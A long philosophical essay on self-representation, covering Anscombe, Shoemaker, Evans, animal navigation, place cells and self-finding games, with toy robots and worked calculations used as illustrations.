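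Perry and the philosopher John Campbell think that vision presents things from a point without representing anyone at that point. On their view, Vashti sees the lamp as "to the left", but not as to the left *of* anybody. Mitchell, in *Self-Locating Content in Visual Experience and the ‘Here-Replacement’ Account*, gives an example from touch of an experience that omits one side of a relation. A man moving house finds a piece of furniture too heavy and puts it down. His brother lifts it easily and says it isn't heavy. Whether something is heavy in this sense depends on who is lifting it. But to the first man the furniture felt heavy, not heavy-for-him, and that was enough to make him put it down.

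Perry asks how his view of a coffee cup could represent the cup's position relative to him when he is not in his field of view. Schwenkler replies that vision often represents what is out of sight. A cat behind a picket fence, for example, looks like one continuous cat even though the slats hide parts of it. This shows only that vision could represent the perceiver, so Schwenkler turns to illusions of self-motion, like the one on the train, to show that it does.

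The psychologist Stephen Palmer describes a version that makes it easier to see what changes. A person sits inside a large drum with vertical stripes on its wall. When the drum starts to turn, she sees it turning at first, but soon it seems to stand still and she seems to be spinning the other way.

| Stage | Stripes cross her view | The drum seems to be | She seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drum turns | No | Still | Still |
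| The drum starts turning | Right to left | Turning | Still |
| The illusion begins | Right to left | Still | Turning |

Suppose we leave out the last column, as Perry and Campbell would prefer. The illusion then differs from the first stage only in that the stripes cross her view, which they already did at the second stage. But in the illusion she sees a new motion, and it does not seem to belong to the drum. Schwenkler concludes that she visually experiences *herself* as turning.

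He considers several other explanations. The new motion cannot be just a belief, because someone who knows how the drum works can still have the illusion. It might be dizziness or some other bodily feeling, but he thinks that attending to the other senses tends to weaken the illusion, which suggests that it is mainly visual. He admits that this is an empirical question. Saying that she sees *something* turning is not enough, since that would also describe watching somebody else turn. He also rejects the idea that her *point of view* seems to turn, because a point of view is part of how we see things rather than something we see.

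This list omits the possibility, which Musholt suggested for the train, that the experience has a gap where the perceiver would be. At the second stage, the experience is accurate if the surroundings are turning around the individual at the centre. Once the illusion begins, it is accurate only if that individual is turning while the surroundings stay still. This distinguishes all three stages without an element that stands for the perceiver. Schwenkler could fairly answer that this concedes much of what he wanted, because her visual experience can now be right or wrong about her own movement. But that does not show that the experience contains an *i*.

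### "Here" in place of "me"

Mitchell accepts that one-place descriptions such as "to the left" are not always enough. Suppose a golfer on the fairway sees a ball flying towards her. "Moving towards" is incomplete as a description, because the ball has to be moving towards something. "Approaching" is no better, because the ball might be approaching the green. Seeing it only as moving towards somewhere or someone would not give her a reason to duck. The obvious answer is that she sees it as moving towards *her*.

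Mitchell instead proposes a nonconceptual counterpart of "here", written *h*, which refers to the area centred on the perceiver. The golfer sees the ball as moving towards *h* and avoids it by moving to the left of *h*. She has to know which place to leave, but she does not have to represent it as the place where *she* is. Mitchell prefers *h* because an explanation that uses it accounts for her action as well as one that uses "me", and attributes less to her.

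His golfer is standing still. A moving perceiver is a harder test of whether "here" is enough. Suppose R3 drives east from (2,3) at one metre per second while a ball rolls south from (5,6) at the same speed. The ball is never heading for R3's current position, but the two collide after three seconds at (5,3). Measured from R3, the ball is at (3,3), then (2,2), then (1,1), then (0,0), getting closer but always in the same direction. R3 could use these numbers to avoid the collision without representing whose position (0,0) is. So "here" is still enough, provided that it always refers to R3's current position.

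This proviso causes trouble when Mitchell applies his account to the drum. Before the illusion, he suggests, the whole visible world seems to turn around *h*, and during the illusion *h* seems to turn while the world stays still. Schwenkler had already dismissed "here is moving" as nonsense, because places do not move. Mitchell replies that *h* can *seem* to turn even if the place it refers to cannot. That may be acceptable for an illusion, which is mistaken anyway, but he also describes the ordinary, accurate experience of walking down the street as *h* moving through the visible world. It is never true that *h* is moving if *h* refers to a place, and if it refers to whoever occupies the place, it refers to the perceiver and is hard to distinguish from *i*. Mitchell's account therefore works well for the approaching ball, but a gap in the content explains the drum better.

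### What a creature could do with a self-file

A creature that can represent only "here" can duck, reach for food and find its way around. To find out whether it also has a self-file, we have to look at how it uses information about itself after it has moved elsewhere.

Suppose R3 drives through a patch of oil at (3,3) and continues to (5,7). If it can record only what it finds at each place, it can remember that there was oil at (3,3) and avoid that spot in future. But this memory gives it no reason to brake early from now on, because it would have the same memory if it had only seen the oil from a distance. An engineer could add a switch that turns on when oil gets on the wheels and makes the robot brake early. The switch would not need to represent the robot. But she would have to add a separate switch for each other thing that might happen to R3, whereas a robot with a self-file could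 record them all in one place.

A better test would therefore use a situation that nobody has prepared the robot for. The robot could watch R1 and R5 drive through wet paint and then skid, and later drive through wet paint itself. If it brakes early without ever having skidded, it has applied to itself what it learned about the others. Similarly, a dog that always gives way to the neighbour's dog might see a newcomer chase the neighbour's dog off. If the first dog then gives way to the newcomer the first time they meet, it may have ranked itself below both.

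One success of this kind would not be decisive, because the dog might just follow the rule that anything that frightens the neighbour's dog is dangerous, which does not specify who is in danger. But explaining every new case this way would require a new special rule each time, while a self-file would explain them all. Feelings about other individuals might provide further evidence. Schellenberg points out that a creature with only "here" can represent another animal as angry, or as angry at this place, but not as angry with *it*. Mitchell allows that pride, shame and embarrassment may likewise require more than *h*.

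The third robot would fail these tests. Its reading, (2,3), works like the dot labelled "here" on a map, and nothing it does requires an *i*. In terms of information, it belongs at Degree 0. Bermúdez would probably not credit it with representations at all, because it always responds to the same reading and goal in the same way, rather like the wasp.

The fourth robot could pass them if it were able to learn by watching the others. The information it keeps under "R3" after its trial move is much like a self-file. But Peacocke's *i* refers automatically to whoever has it, whereas "R3" refers to R3 in any robot's list, so the fourth robot had to find out which entry was its own and could have got this wrong. Suppose R5 had rolled a metre east at the same moment and the robot had linked itself to the R5 entry. It would have subtracted (9,3) from the goal, driven (−4,4) from (3,3), and ended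 up at (−1,7), six metres from the goal.

If the entry itself is the robot's *i*, the robot now has a self-file about another robot, which is impossible on Peacocke's account. His defenders would do better to identify *i* with whatever in the robot marks an entry as the one to steer by. This mark would refer to R3 because it is in R3, and the robot would have misidentified R3 as R5. But then the robot already had something that could serve as an *i* before the trial move, and it learned from the move only which entry to mark.

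## The view that one must think of oneself as oneself

The fourth robot could have linked itself to R5's entry by mistake. People make similar mistakes with mirrors and old photographs, but nobody picks out the wrong person by thinking "I". On the most demanding view, only "I" thoughts, called de se thoughts, count as self-representation. The idea is at least as old as John Locke, who is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as defining a person partly as a being that can "consider it self as it self".

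The argument for this view is that any weaker form of self-representation leaves a question open. If Perry hears in the supermarket that the only bearded philosopher in the shop is making a mess, he can sensibly ask, "Is that me?" Once he thinks "I am making a mess", that question is settled. The minimal view counts all his earlier thoughts about the messy shopper as self-representations, although none of them settled it. A connection to action doesn't obviously settle it either. The second robot steers by the R3 entry, but it cannot ask whose entry that is, so it can hardly know the answer.

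Even if everyone agreed to use "self-representation" broadly and keep "self-awareness" for thoughts with "I" in them, which would settle any dispute about words, a substantive question would remain about whether weaker forms of self-representation together ever amount to such a thought. Suppose a creature has a symbol that refers to that creature, stores a great deal of knowledge under it, and uses it for nobody else. Does the creature thereby think of itself as itself?

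### The people with "A" on their wrists

In her 1975 paper "The First Person", collected in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes people who have all this and may still lack self-consciousness. Everyone in her imaginary society has two names. One is a letter from "B" to "Z" on the person's chest and back, where other people can see it and he can't. The other is "A", which everyone has on the inside of the wrist. People use the letters on chests and backs to report what others do, and "A" to report what they do themselves. If B sees a hand open a window and reads "A" on its wrist, he says "A opened the window". If C tells him that B left the gate open, he concludes that A left the gate open. Whether these reports are true depends on what B did.

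B can make mistakes. In a crowd, he might read "A" on C's wrist and announce that A is bleeding when only C is. But he usually gets it right, and he learns a good deal about B under the name "A". He finds out what B has done much as he finds out what C has done, by looking, listening and drawing conclusions. The only difference is that he sees some parts of B unusually well and others unusually badly. For readers who find such people hard to imagine, Anscombe suggests machines with scanners, whose programs turn whatever appears on their screens into reports.

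One might object that B observes his own activities and is therefore conscious of himself, which is all "self-conscious" means. Anscombe replies that we mean something more, which people express with "I" and not with "A". She illustrates this with William James's story of a man nicknamed Baldy, who fell out of a carriage when its door flew open. The rest of the party stopped at once, and he asked whether anyone had fallen out. When they told him that Baldy had, he said, "Poor Baldy!" He was conscious and knew or suspected that someone had fallen, but he was still looking for the person it had happened to. His friends could see that something was wrong, and Anscombe thinks we would soon notice the same thing about A-users, so the difference between them and us is not a private feeling.

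Self-consciousness doesn't require the word "I" either. She also imagines a language without "I" whose speakers use their own names, as small children sometimes do, and could be as self-conscious as anyone. Anderson and Perlis made a similar point with JP-B4, whose own name functioned as "I", and a supporter of the action view could take the point further. When B decides to open a window, he presumably knows what he is about to do before he reads anybody's wrist. If he records that knowledge under "A", and what he learns about A directly guides his movements, it is hard to see what "A" still lacks. If he doesn't, the A-users are missing exactly what the action view requires. The A-user example is therefore much stronger against accounts that rely on reference alone than against accounts that rely on what a symbol does.

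### What a rule of reference leaves out

Kaplan's rule is that "I" refers to whoever produces it. Anscombe accepts that if X says "I am standing", the remark is true if and only if X is standing. But the same holds when X uses "A" instead of "I", so the rule cannot explain how the two words differ.

Saying that "I" is the word each person uses to speak of *himself* does not repair the rule, because this "himself" has to be explained in terms of "I". Suppose John Smith talks about John Horatio Auberon Smith, a man named in a will, without knowing that he is that man. He is speaking of himself. Adding that the speaker must do so knowingly and intentionally doesn't help, because Smith knowingly and intentionally speaks of the man in the will, who is Smith. But he doesn't realise that he *himself* is the man. This is Castañeda's "he himself", for which ancient Greek had a special pronoun, and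 we can explain it only by saying that Smith is not ready to think "I am that man", which makes the repaired rule circular. The circle is obvious when the rule is stated in the first person, since "'I' is the word I use to refer to myself" helps only someone who already takes "myself" to mean "myself as myself".

Lucy O'Brien and others reply that nobody should have expected the rule to explain self-consciousness. Garret (1994), in *Anscombe and the First Person*, agrees that the rule cannot be a complete account of "I", but considers it an indispensable part of one, because it explains why X's remark "I am F" is true just when X is F. This seems right. A listener uses the rule to work out whom a remark is about, and there is no reason it should also show what the speaker must be able to think.

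Kaplan himself went further. Gottlob Frege had written that everyone is presented to himself in a special and primitive way, and Kaplan claimed that this way is simply the character of "I", the rule for the word. If A-users follow the same rule without being presented to themselves in Frege's way, Kaplan's claim is false.

Javier Vidal, a philosopher at the University of Concepción in Chile, denies that the rule fixes what "A" refers to, and concludes that the example does not count against the rule. He is right that A-users apply "A" to a body because of a mark on its wrist, while nobody applies "I" on such grounds. But, as with "I", B's report that A is bleeding is false if B is unhurt, even when B has been looking at C's wrist.

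### Does "I" refer to anything?

Anscombe herself drew a more radical conclusion, that "I" does not refer at all. If it did, she argues, the thinker would need some way of getting hold of the right object. The word "this" can fail to refer even when there is an object for it to latch on to. Someone arrives with a box and says, "This is all that is left of poor Jones," meaning the ashes. Unknown to him, the box is empty, so "this" latches on to the box but refers to nothing. "I" does not seem able to fail in this way. Anscombe then describes someone floating in a tank of tepid water, unable to see or speak and numb all over. Their body is no longer present to their senses, but they can still think, "I won't let this happen again!" If "I" always picks out something present to the thinker, the only candidate left seems to be Descartes's purely thinking mind. But even Descartes would have to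 assume that the same mind is present from one thought to the next, and that "I" is one thinker rather than ten thinking in unison.

Anscombe takes this as a reason to give up the assumption that "I" refers. In her view, someone who thinks "I fell" is aware of a fall without connecting it to a separately conceived subject, much as Latin speakers say *ambulo*, "I walk", without a subject term. The thought concerns a particular body because what happens to that body makes the thought true or false. Her view is close to that of the philosophers who hold that nothing in the antelope's perception stands for the antelope. But she is describing reflective thought, where most of them would expect something to stand for the thinker.

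Few philosophers have followed her this far. Haddock (2019), in *I am NN*, reconstructs her argument to bring out what is true in it. Noonan, in *The First Person and "The First Person"*, agrees with the majority that "I" refers automatically, as "here" and "now" do. But he thinks she was partly right, because if the reference is automatic, a person can refer to herself self-consciously without first picking out a subject to attach a predicate to.

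### Judgements that cannot mistake the person

Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished two ways of using "I". In a tangle of bodies, someone may see another person's broken arm and judge "I have a broken arm". If she feels a pain in an arm and judges "I have a pain", she cannot make this mistake, and it would make no sense for her to wonder whether the pain she feels is hers.

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker turned this into a definition, which *Self-Identification and Self-Reference* quotes. Applied to "I", an error through misidentification has three steps:

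1. A person knows, of some particular thing, that it is F.
2. She mistakenly takes that thing to be herself.
3. For that reason alone, she judges "I am F".

A judgement is immune to this error if nobody who makes it on the same grounds could go wrong by these steps. The same judgement can be immune on some grounds and not on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient named Smith who judges "I am jealous". If he relies on introspection, his judgement may be immune. If he relies on overhearing his analyst say that Smith is jealous, it isn't, because the analyst may mean another Smith. An immune judgement can still be false. Someone might mistake a sensation of cold for a pain, and so be wrong about what she feels but not about who feels it.

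Some philosophers prefer a stricter test, immunity to *which*-misidentification. A judgement passes only if whatever undermines the evidence that *I* am F also undermines the evidence that anyone is. Suppose a woman on a train hears a phone and thinks "my phone is ringing". She cannot make Shoemaker's error, because she doesn't know of any particular phone that it is ringing. But her judgement fails the stricter test, because if she finds that her own phone is silent, she will still have good reason to think that somebody's is ringing. Memory may also pass Shoemaker's test but fail this one. If surgeons could copy another person's memories into my brain, I might lose my reason to think that I once saw Venice but still have reason to think that someone did.

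Some patients with schizophrenia report that another person implants thoughts in their minds, which seems to be a real exception to this immunity. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these patients still experience the thoughts as occurring in them and deny only having produced them. The immunity may therefore cover whose mind a thought is in but not who produced it.

Shoemaker argued that not all self-knowledge can rest on recognising something as oneself. If it could, immunity would matter little. But to recognise something as oneself, one must already know something about oneself. JP-B4, for example, could recognise its torso by colour only if it already knew what colour its torso was. Likewise, if I recognise the bleeding man in a mirror as me because he waves when I wave, I must already know that *I* am waving. At some point, I must know something about myself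 that I did not learn by recognising anyone.

The fourth robot's trial move follows the same pattern. The robot found its own entry by comparing the changes on the list with its own command to drive a metre east. From the list alone, it could have learned that R3 had moved east, which would have been useless to a robot that didn't know it was R3. The comparison had to use the command without a name attached. On one influential reading, the German philosopher J. G. Fichte objected in the 1790s to earlier accounts of self-consciousness for a similar reason. Those accounts described a self that reflects on itself as an object, but the reflecting self must already be aware that the object is itself.

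This argument shows that some self-knowledge comes without identification, but not what form that knowledge takes. The robot's command contained no symbol for the robot, and the simplest bodily information might likewise contain no representation of the subject. A defender of the demanding view still has to explain how anyone gets from such information to a thought about herself.

### Evans on "I" and "here"

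Gareth Evans offered the fullest explanation in his posthumous book *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He thought that "I" should be compared with "here", not with "this", the comparison that had led to the trouble in the tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought* illustrates the likeness with weasels. If I see a weasel, I tend to think "there is a weasel here", without first identifying the place where I see it as *here*. If I believe that there is a weasel in the Wild Wood, I will do nothing about it unless I also believe that the Wild Wood is here. Thoughts with "I" are also directly linked to experience and action. A headache leads me straight to "I have a headache", and the belief that a weasel is about to attack *me* leads me straight to act.

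This gives Evans an answer to Anscombe's tank example. A person can think about the place she is in even when she sees and hears nothing there, because she is still disposed to let sights and sounds guide her thoughts about it. In the tank, she is likewise disposed to think "I am cold" as soon as feeling returns to her skin. Her thought can refer to her because these dispositions persist while the information is cut off.

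So far, this account is close to Perry's self-notion. But Evans thought that a person must also understand that she is one object among many in an objective world, an idea he took from P. F. Strawson's work on Kant. She has to know what it would be for her to be at any place on an objective map, one with no privileged "here". The lost hiker in the Desolation Wilderness has this ability. He can suppose that he is at Clyde Lake, work out what he ought to see from there, and compare it with what he does see. Evans regarded this as a practical ability and didn't think people reason explicitly over maps whenever they think "I".

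One motive for this demand is Gareth Evans's *generality constraint*. Anyone who can think that Ann is hungry and that Ben is asleep must also be able to think that Ann is asleep, since she already has the ideas this thought requires. By the same reasoning, someone who really thinks about herself must be able to think that she is asleep, that she was born on a Tuesday, or that she will one day be dead. She can't learn any of these things from the inside. She can understand them only if she takes the person whose headaches she feels to be the same sort of thing as Ann and Ben.

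The account has an awkward consequence. Suppose my introspective information came from one person and my bodily sensations from another. Evans concluded that my "I" would then refer to nobody, even though it would seem to me that I was thinking about myself. In Perry's example of the crossed stomach nerves, I still have a self-notion, but it contains a mistake. Perry's verdict seems more natural, since there is still a thinker for the thought to be about. It also preserves the feature that made "I" seem special, which is that it never fails to refer.

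Evans also held that thinking of an object requires knowing which object it is, and he based this on his conception of what he called the fundamental level of thought. Sainsbury (2025) considers that conception flawed, but thinks one can reject it without losing much else in Evans's book. If Sainsbury is right, the demand for an objective map needs a separate defence. The generality constraint may provide part of that defence, but someone could perhaps think "I was born on a Tuesday" without being able to place herself on any map.

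### Conditions for self-awareness

These arguments and the earlier ones yield five candidate conditions. Their defenders disagree about which are necessary.

| Condition | Who requires it | Does the fourth robot meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference:** it has a symbol that refers to it | Evans, Anderson and Perlis; Anscombe rejects it | Yes |
| **Direct use:** what it learns about itself guides what it does, with no further belief about who it is | Perry, Millikan, Anderson and Perlis, Evans | Yes, after its trial move |
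| **No identification:** it knows some things about itself without having recognised anything as itself | Shoemaker, Evans, Anscombe | Barely |
| **Generality:** it can apply to itself whatever it can apply to others | Evans | Yes, for what the list covers |
| **Objective place:** it understands what it would be for it to be anywhere on the map | Evans, following Strawson | Arguably |

The robot does worst on *no identification*. During its trial move, it is much like Baldy, since it sends a command to its own motors and then consults a list to find out who moved. Afterwards it has the answer, but the camera's information still arrives under the name "R3", and the robot can treat it as information about itself only if it has linked itself to the right entry. An A-user relies on the mark on a wrist in the same way. Without such a link, the robot has only the command it gives its motors. By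 Anscombe's standard, it is presumably one of her machines. An engineer could narrow the gap by sending readings from the wheels and battery straight into the robot's file on itself.

*Objective place* is harder to judge. The robot can work out that if it were at (8,3), it would have to drive (−3,4), and during the trial move it treats every entry on the list as possibly its own. If understanding these possibilities is a practical ability, the robot has a modest form of it. Someone who objects that the engineer did all the understanding when she wrote the program would have to name something that people do with such possibilities and the robot cannot, since people got their abilities from evolution and upbringing. A fair candidate is using the possibilities for purposes that nobody planned, such as working out what R5 can see from its position.

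The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that self-consciousness is presumably a form of consciousness. If so, being conscious is a sixth condition, and a machine might fail it even if it met the other five.

### Infants, animals and the origin of "I"

Together, these conditions probably exclude young babies and most animals. A hungry baby is unlikely to think of itself as one person among many, and the squirrel judging its jump has no obvious need to think that it might have been in another tree.

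Some defenders would accept this. Anscombe agreed with James that consciousness is quite distinct from self-consciousness, so she could deny that a baby thinks of itself as itself without denying that it feels hungry or sees its mother. The more serious problem is that the view makes only one distinction. It groups the squirrel, which uses information about its own reach every time it jumps, with the first robot, which cannot use its own entry at all. A defender can reply that the conditions are separate abilities, and that a creature may have some without the rest. The baby probably has something like *direct use*, and its feelings do not depend on recognising anyone, even though it lacks *generality*. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up some of the original claim. If the abilities are separable and each affects what a creature can do, insisting that only the full set deserves the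 name looks more like a choice of terminology.

The other objection is that the view leaves the origin of self-awareness unexplained. If a child needs I-thoughts to learn "I", as Bermúdez's paradox suggests, she cannot get her first I-thoughts by learning the word.

Anscombe thought she had probably acquired such thoughts by learning to say what she had done and was doing, which she called "an amazing feat of imitation". On her account, "I" doesn't refer, so the child doesn't first have to grasp that it refers to her, and one step in the paradox disappears. But a child who copied her mother exactly would use "I" for her mother, as her mother does. She has to apply her mother's way of using the word to her own case, and that is the ability that needed explaining.

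Evans's account does better because its parts could develop at different times. A baby could have the routes from sensation to action from the start, later begin to keep track of places and people, and only then come to treat the one who feels hunger as one of those people. This order is plausible, but Evans's arguments are about what self-conscious thought requires, so they do not establish when children acquire each part.

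Philosophers who think that I-thoughts have no simpler parts cannot give such an account, but they can still point out that explaining how someone acquires an ability differs from defining it. Nobody can define the experience of red in simpler terms, but biologists can explain a good deal about how people come to have it, and the same may be true of the ability to think "I".

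## Whether finding one's way requires picking oneself out

Desert ants can run home across more than a hundred metres of bare ground. Nobody supposes that an ant thinks of itself as one ant among many, as Evans required of anyone who thinks "I". But it may still need a simpler representation of itself to find its way home. If it does, self-representation is common among animals, and the philosophers who leave the self out of perception are wrong about a large part of animal life. Whether an animal needs such a representation depends on how it keeps track of where it is, and there is more than one way to do that.

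### The way home as a pair of numbers

An ant looking for food takes a winding path, but once it finds some, it runs more or less straight back to the nest. It does this by dead reckoning, which means adding up one's own movements to keep track of the way back to a starting point. The ant gets its direction from the sky and its distance from its steps.

Suppose the ant runs 12 metres east and then 5 metres north, where it finds a dead fly. We can write its way home as a pair of numbers, metres east and metres north, as we did for the robots. The pair starts at (0,0), and the ant subtracts each movement from it.

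| Stage | Movement since the last stage | Stored way home |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the nest | None | (0,0) |
| End of the first leg | (12,0) | (−12,0) |
| At the fly | (0,5) | (−12,−5) |
| Halfway back | (−6,−2.5) | (−6,−2.5) |
| At the nest | (−6,−2.5) | (0,0) |

The ant covered 17 metres on the way out, but the straight run back, calculated from the pair at the fly, is √(12² + 5²) = 13 metres. The ant only has to run in the direction that brings the pair back to (0,0), so it doesn't have to remember its path.

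The pair is a representation because it carries information about where the nest is, guides the ant, and can be wrong. If an experimenter moves the ant from the fly to a spot six metres further south, the ant still runs 12 metres west and 5 metres south. It ends up six metres south of the nest and searches there in loops. Experimenters have also fitted ants with stilts at the food, and these ants ran past the nest on the way back because each step covered more ground.

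Nothing in the pair (−12, −5) stands for the ant. We can read the pair as giving the nest's position relative to the ant or, with the signs reversed, the ant's position relative to the nest, and nothing the ant does favours one reading over the other. The nest has no symbol of its own either, and is just the place where both numbers should reach zero.

The ant need not recognise the movements it adds up as its own, because it has no access to any other ant's steps and so cannot confuse those with its own. It leaves out the six metres the experimenter carried it because its legs took no steps, not because it judged that somebody else was moving it. In this respect it is like the third robot, which received only its own position.

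### Cells that fire in one place

The ant's pair leads to only one place. A rat can learn where a platform lies hidden under the surface of a pool and swim to it from different starting points. O'Keefe (1994), in *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality*, explains such abilities with a theory he developed with Lynn Nadel. They think that animals store maps of places, with the distances and directions between them, in a part of the brain called the hippocampus. Animals can also find their way without a map, by approaching a landmark or by learning a response such as turning left at a corner. Animals with damage to the hippocampus cannot learn to find the hidden platform, though they have no trouble when they can see it.

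The theory began with recordings of single cells in the hippocampus. Each of these cells, which neuroscientists call *place cells*, was active only when the animal went to a particular place. Neuroscientists later found cells in a neighbouring area that signal which way the animal is facing, wherever it is, and evidence that information about its speed also reaches the hippocampus. Adding up speed over time gives distance, so O'Keefe had places, directions and distances, which are all a map needs.

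O'Keefe also suggested that a rat could work out where it is on such a map by using the centre of the surrounding landmarks as the origin. Suppose that, measured in metres from the rat, a lamp is at (−1,−1), a white card at (3,−1) and a door at (1,2). The average of these positions is (1,0), so the centre is one metre east of the rat, and the rat is at (−1,0) on the map. If it remembers food at (2,2) on the map, it has to move by (2,2) − (−1,0) = (3,2). In his model, the layout of the landmarks also supplies the direction we have called east.

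The philosopher John Campbell objected that this map is not objective, because the rat calculates it from its own viewpoint and uses it only for its own purposes. O'Keefe answered that rats explore new places out of curiosity and can map an area where they have never needed anything. But he conceded that a rat's map is in some sense fixed to the rat's current location. When the rat moves, a copy of the command to its muscles shifts the map by the expected distance. He speculated that in other, more developed animals, the point of view could move across the map while the body stayed in place.

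This leaves open what a place cell's activity represents. The activity depends on both the rat and the place, so if a cell fires when the rat is in a corner, we could take its activity to represent the rat as being in the corner, or only the corner. Suppose a warehouse plan has a lamp in each bay that lights up when the night watchman is in that bay. Anyone who knows how the plan works can use it to find him. But the lamps stand for bays, and "lit" could mean "the watchman is here" or just "here". If the warehouse hired a second watchman, and the lamps glowed red for one man and green for the other, the colours would stand for the men.

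On this comparison, place cells give the rat a map that marks "here" but not necessarily "me". Neuroscientists have since found cells in the hippocampus of bats and rats that respond to the position of another animal, so the map may also mark a position that the animal must not confuse with its own. But it seems likely that the brain's wiring keeps the two signals apart, as the engineer's wiring did in the second robot, and that the animal never has to find out which is which.

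Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, doubt that we should explain navigation by an inner map at all, because something would have to read the map. People need intelligence to read a paper map, so a theory that puts a map in the brain without explaining its reader has assumed the ability it was meant to explain. If the reader is a smaller mind, that mind needs explaining too. Their title alludes to Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake cannot list a cake, even a small one, among its ingredients. In their view, place cells need explaining and are not themselves an explanation. A scientist who can see both the rat and its box may find that a cell fires in one corner, but the rat's brain has no outside view from which to compare the firing with the corner.

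The regress is avoidable in principle. In the third robot, a circuit reads the position (2,3) and subtracts it from the goal, which requires no intelligence. But we know about that circuit because we designed it. In the rat, researchers have to find the equivalent circuit, and Guest and Martin are right that calling the hippocampus a map doesn't identify it.

Experiments that activate place cells can show that the brain uses their signal, which recordings alone cannot. Researchers at University College London used light to activate the place cells for a spot where mice had learned to expect a reward, and the mice licked as if they had arrived. The brain evidently uses the signal, but the signal could mean either "I am at the reward" or "the reward is here", since either would make a thirsty mouse lick.

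### A dot on the map

Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, thinks the human mind builds a model of the world in which its own situation is what she calls a free parameter, a value that can change while the rest of the model stays the same. To locate oneself is to connect one's present experience to a point in this model, much as the red dot on a museum plan shows visitors where they are in the building. In people, the model includes causes, other people and their histories as well as space.

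A "You are here" dot on a map is useful only to someone who can apply it. In *Abusing One's Position*, Price remembers standing at a map in an American airport beside a couple who were trying to work out where they were. The man found a red dot and the words "You are here" in the key at the side, and announced that they were right off the map. He could read the words, but he had mistaken the key's explanation of the dot for the dot itself.

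Price also explains when, on Ismael's account, a creature needs a dot. Once Perry's Z-landers travel, or talk to people in other places, they need a map that doesn't favour anyone's viewpoint. But nobody can act on such a map until something distinguishes his own position from the others. The claim about travel is too strong as a general rule, because an ant travels all day and tracks its changing position with a running total, without any such map.

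There are still good reasons for a system to store its own position separately. One is that updating takes less computation. Suppose R3 keeps track of the goal and the other four robots, and then drives one metre east. The table compares a list measured from R3 with a map measured from the corner of the floor.

| Entry | Measured from R3, before | Measured from R3, after | On the map, before | On the map, after |
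|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | (3,4) | (2,4) | (5,7) | (5,7) |
| R1 | (−1,3) | (−2,3) | (1,6) | (1,6) |
| R2 | (4,−2) | (3,−2) | (6,1) | (6,1) |
| R4 | (3,−1) | (2,−1) | (5,2) | (5,2) |
| R5 | (6,0) | (5,0) | (8,3) | (8,3) |
| R3 | No entry | No entry | (2,3) | (3,3) |

The move changes five entries in the list but only one on the map. With a thousand landmarks, it would change a thousand entries in the list and still only one on the map. The robot with a map loses some of this saving because it has to do a subtraction whenever it heads for a landmark. If it checked its distance from every landmark after every move, it would do as much arithmetic as it would with the list. The map saves work when the robot remembers many landmarks but heads for only one at a time, as an animal with a large territory presumably does.

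R3 could also leave its old list alone, keep a running total of its movements since it made the list, and subtract that total from any entry it needs. But this would amount to using a map with a dot, because the old list is a map whose origin is the spot where R3 made it, and the running total is R3's position on that map.

Representing one's own position separately also makes it easier to act on relations between other things. A commuter who ran into roadworks on Monday may take a different street on Tuesday, although the view from her front door is the same. Her choice depends on where the roadworks are relative to her office.

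A system that measures everything from itself can still, in principle, represent relations between two other things. Measured from R3, R1 is at (−1,3) and R5 at (6,0), so the way from R1 to R5 is (6,0) − (−1,3) = (7,−3). On the map it is (8,3) − (1,6), which is also (7,−3), because R3's own position cancels out. To work this out, the system must be able to compare two entries with each other instead of only steering by one. The way from R1 to R5 stays the same while R3 drives around, so it is worth working out once and storing, and a system that stores many such relations has begun to make a map.

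This explains why an animal or a robot would have an entry for its own position, but it doesn't show that the system ever has to find out which entry that is. R3's entry is the one that its own driving changes and that it subtracts from the goal. If engineers build in both connections at the factory, R3 can use the entry as a museum visitor uses the "you are here" dot on a map, without having to work out which entry is its own. A visitor whose map has lost its dot has to work out where it should go.

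### Finding out which figure one controls

Working out where one is differs from working out which individual one is. The museum visitor looks for the right place on a plan that shows no visitors. The first robot, with its unmarked list, has five candidates for being R3. Psychologists have built video games that put people in the same situation.

In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), Julian De Freitas, L. A. Paul and colleagues propose that a self, in computational terms, is a representation of one's body at a specific time and place, together with the recognition that this represents the agent. They made several "self-finding" tasks out of simple video games, in which players could do well only if they identified themselves among a set of candidates. The 124 human players performed nearly optimally, but well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by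 trial and error from rewards, fell far short of that even though they had mastered much more complex video games.

An invented game illustrates how quickly a good player can find the answer. Four identical figures stand on a grid. At each turn, three of them step left, right, up or down at random, and the fourth goes where the player's key sends it. Each of the others has a one in four chance of matching the key by accident. The probability that the player has ruled out all three after *n* presses is therefore

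(1 − (1/4)ⁿ)³

which is 42 per cent after one press, 82 per cent after two and 95 per cent after three. A player who only watched the figures, without comparing their steps with the keys, would never find out.

The algorithms probably struggle because ordinary video games do not require this comparison. The player's figure usually looks the same every time, so an algorithm can learn which key to press for each picture without a separate step of finding itself. Training fixes this connection between picture and key, and the connection is useless if the player controls a different figure in the next round.

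In *The computational self*, Paul calls the task "the avatar problem" and proposes that people also solve it in real life, by matching what they perceive and feel with representations of themselves from the outside. For example, someone looking at a shop's security monitor may lift an arm to see which figure does the same.

A sceptic could object that the player is not himself one of the figures on the screen. He only learns which figure the keys move, which is a causal fact like which lamp a switch controls. The standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, the *partially observable Markov decision process*, treats it the same way. An agent assigns probabilities to the states its world might be in, revises them after each observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result. In the invented game, the hidden state includes which figure the player controls, and the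 agent works this out by the same calculation it would use to locate the treasure. Each figure starts with a probability of 1/4. If the player presses "right" and only the second and third figures step right, the probability rises to 1/2 for each of them and drops to zero for the others.

The standard model, as usually interpreted, does not explicitly represent how people solve problems from their own perspective, so *Reverse-engineering the centered self* extends it. In the extended model, an agent first centres itself on a particular representation of itself and its world, then plans from there. A higher level chooses which problem to solve. On two sets of "centering games", this model explained features of people's behaviour that alternative models did not, especially the difficulty of searching through possible representations of a problem. This is evidence that people centre themselves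 in a separate step, but other systems might solve the same games without that step.

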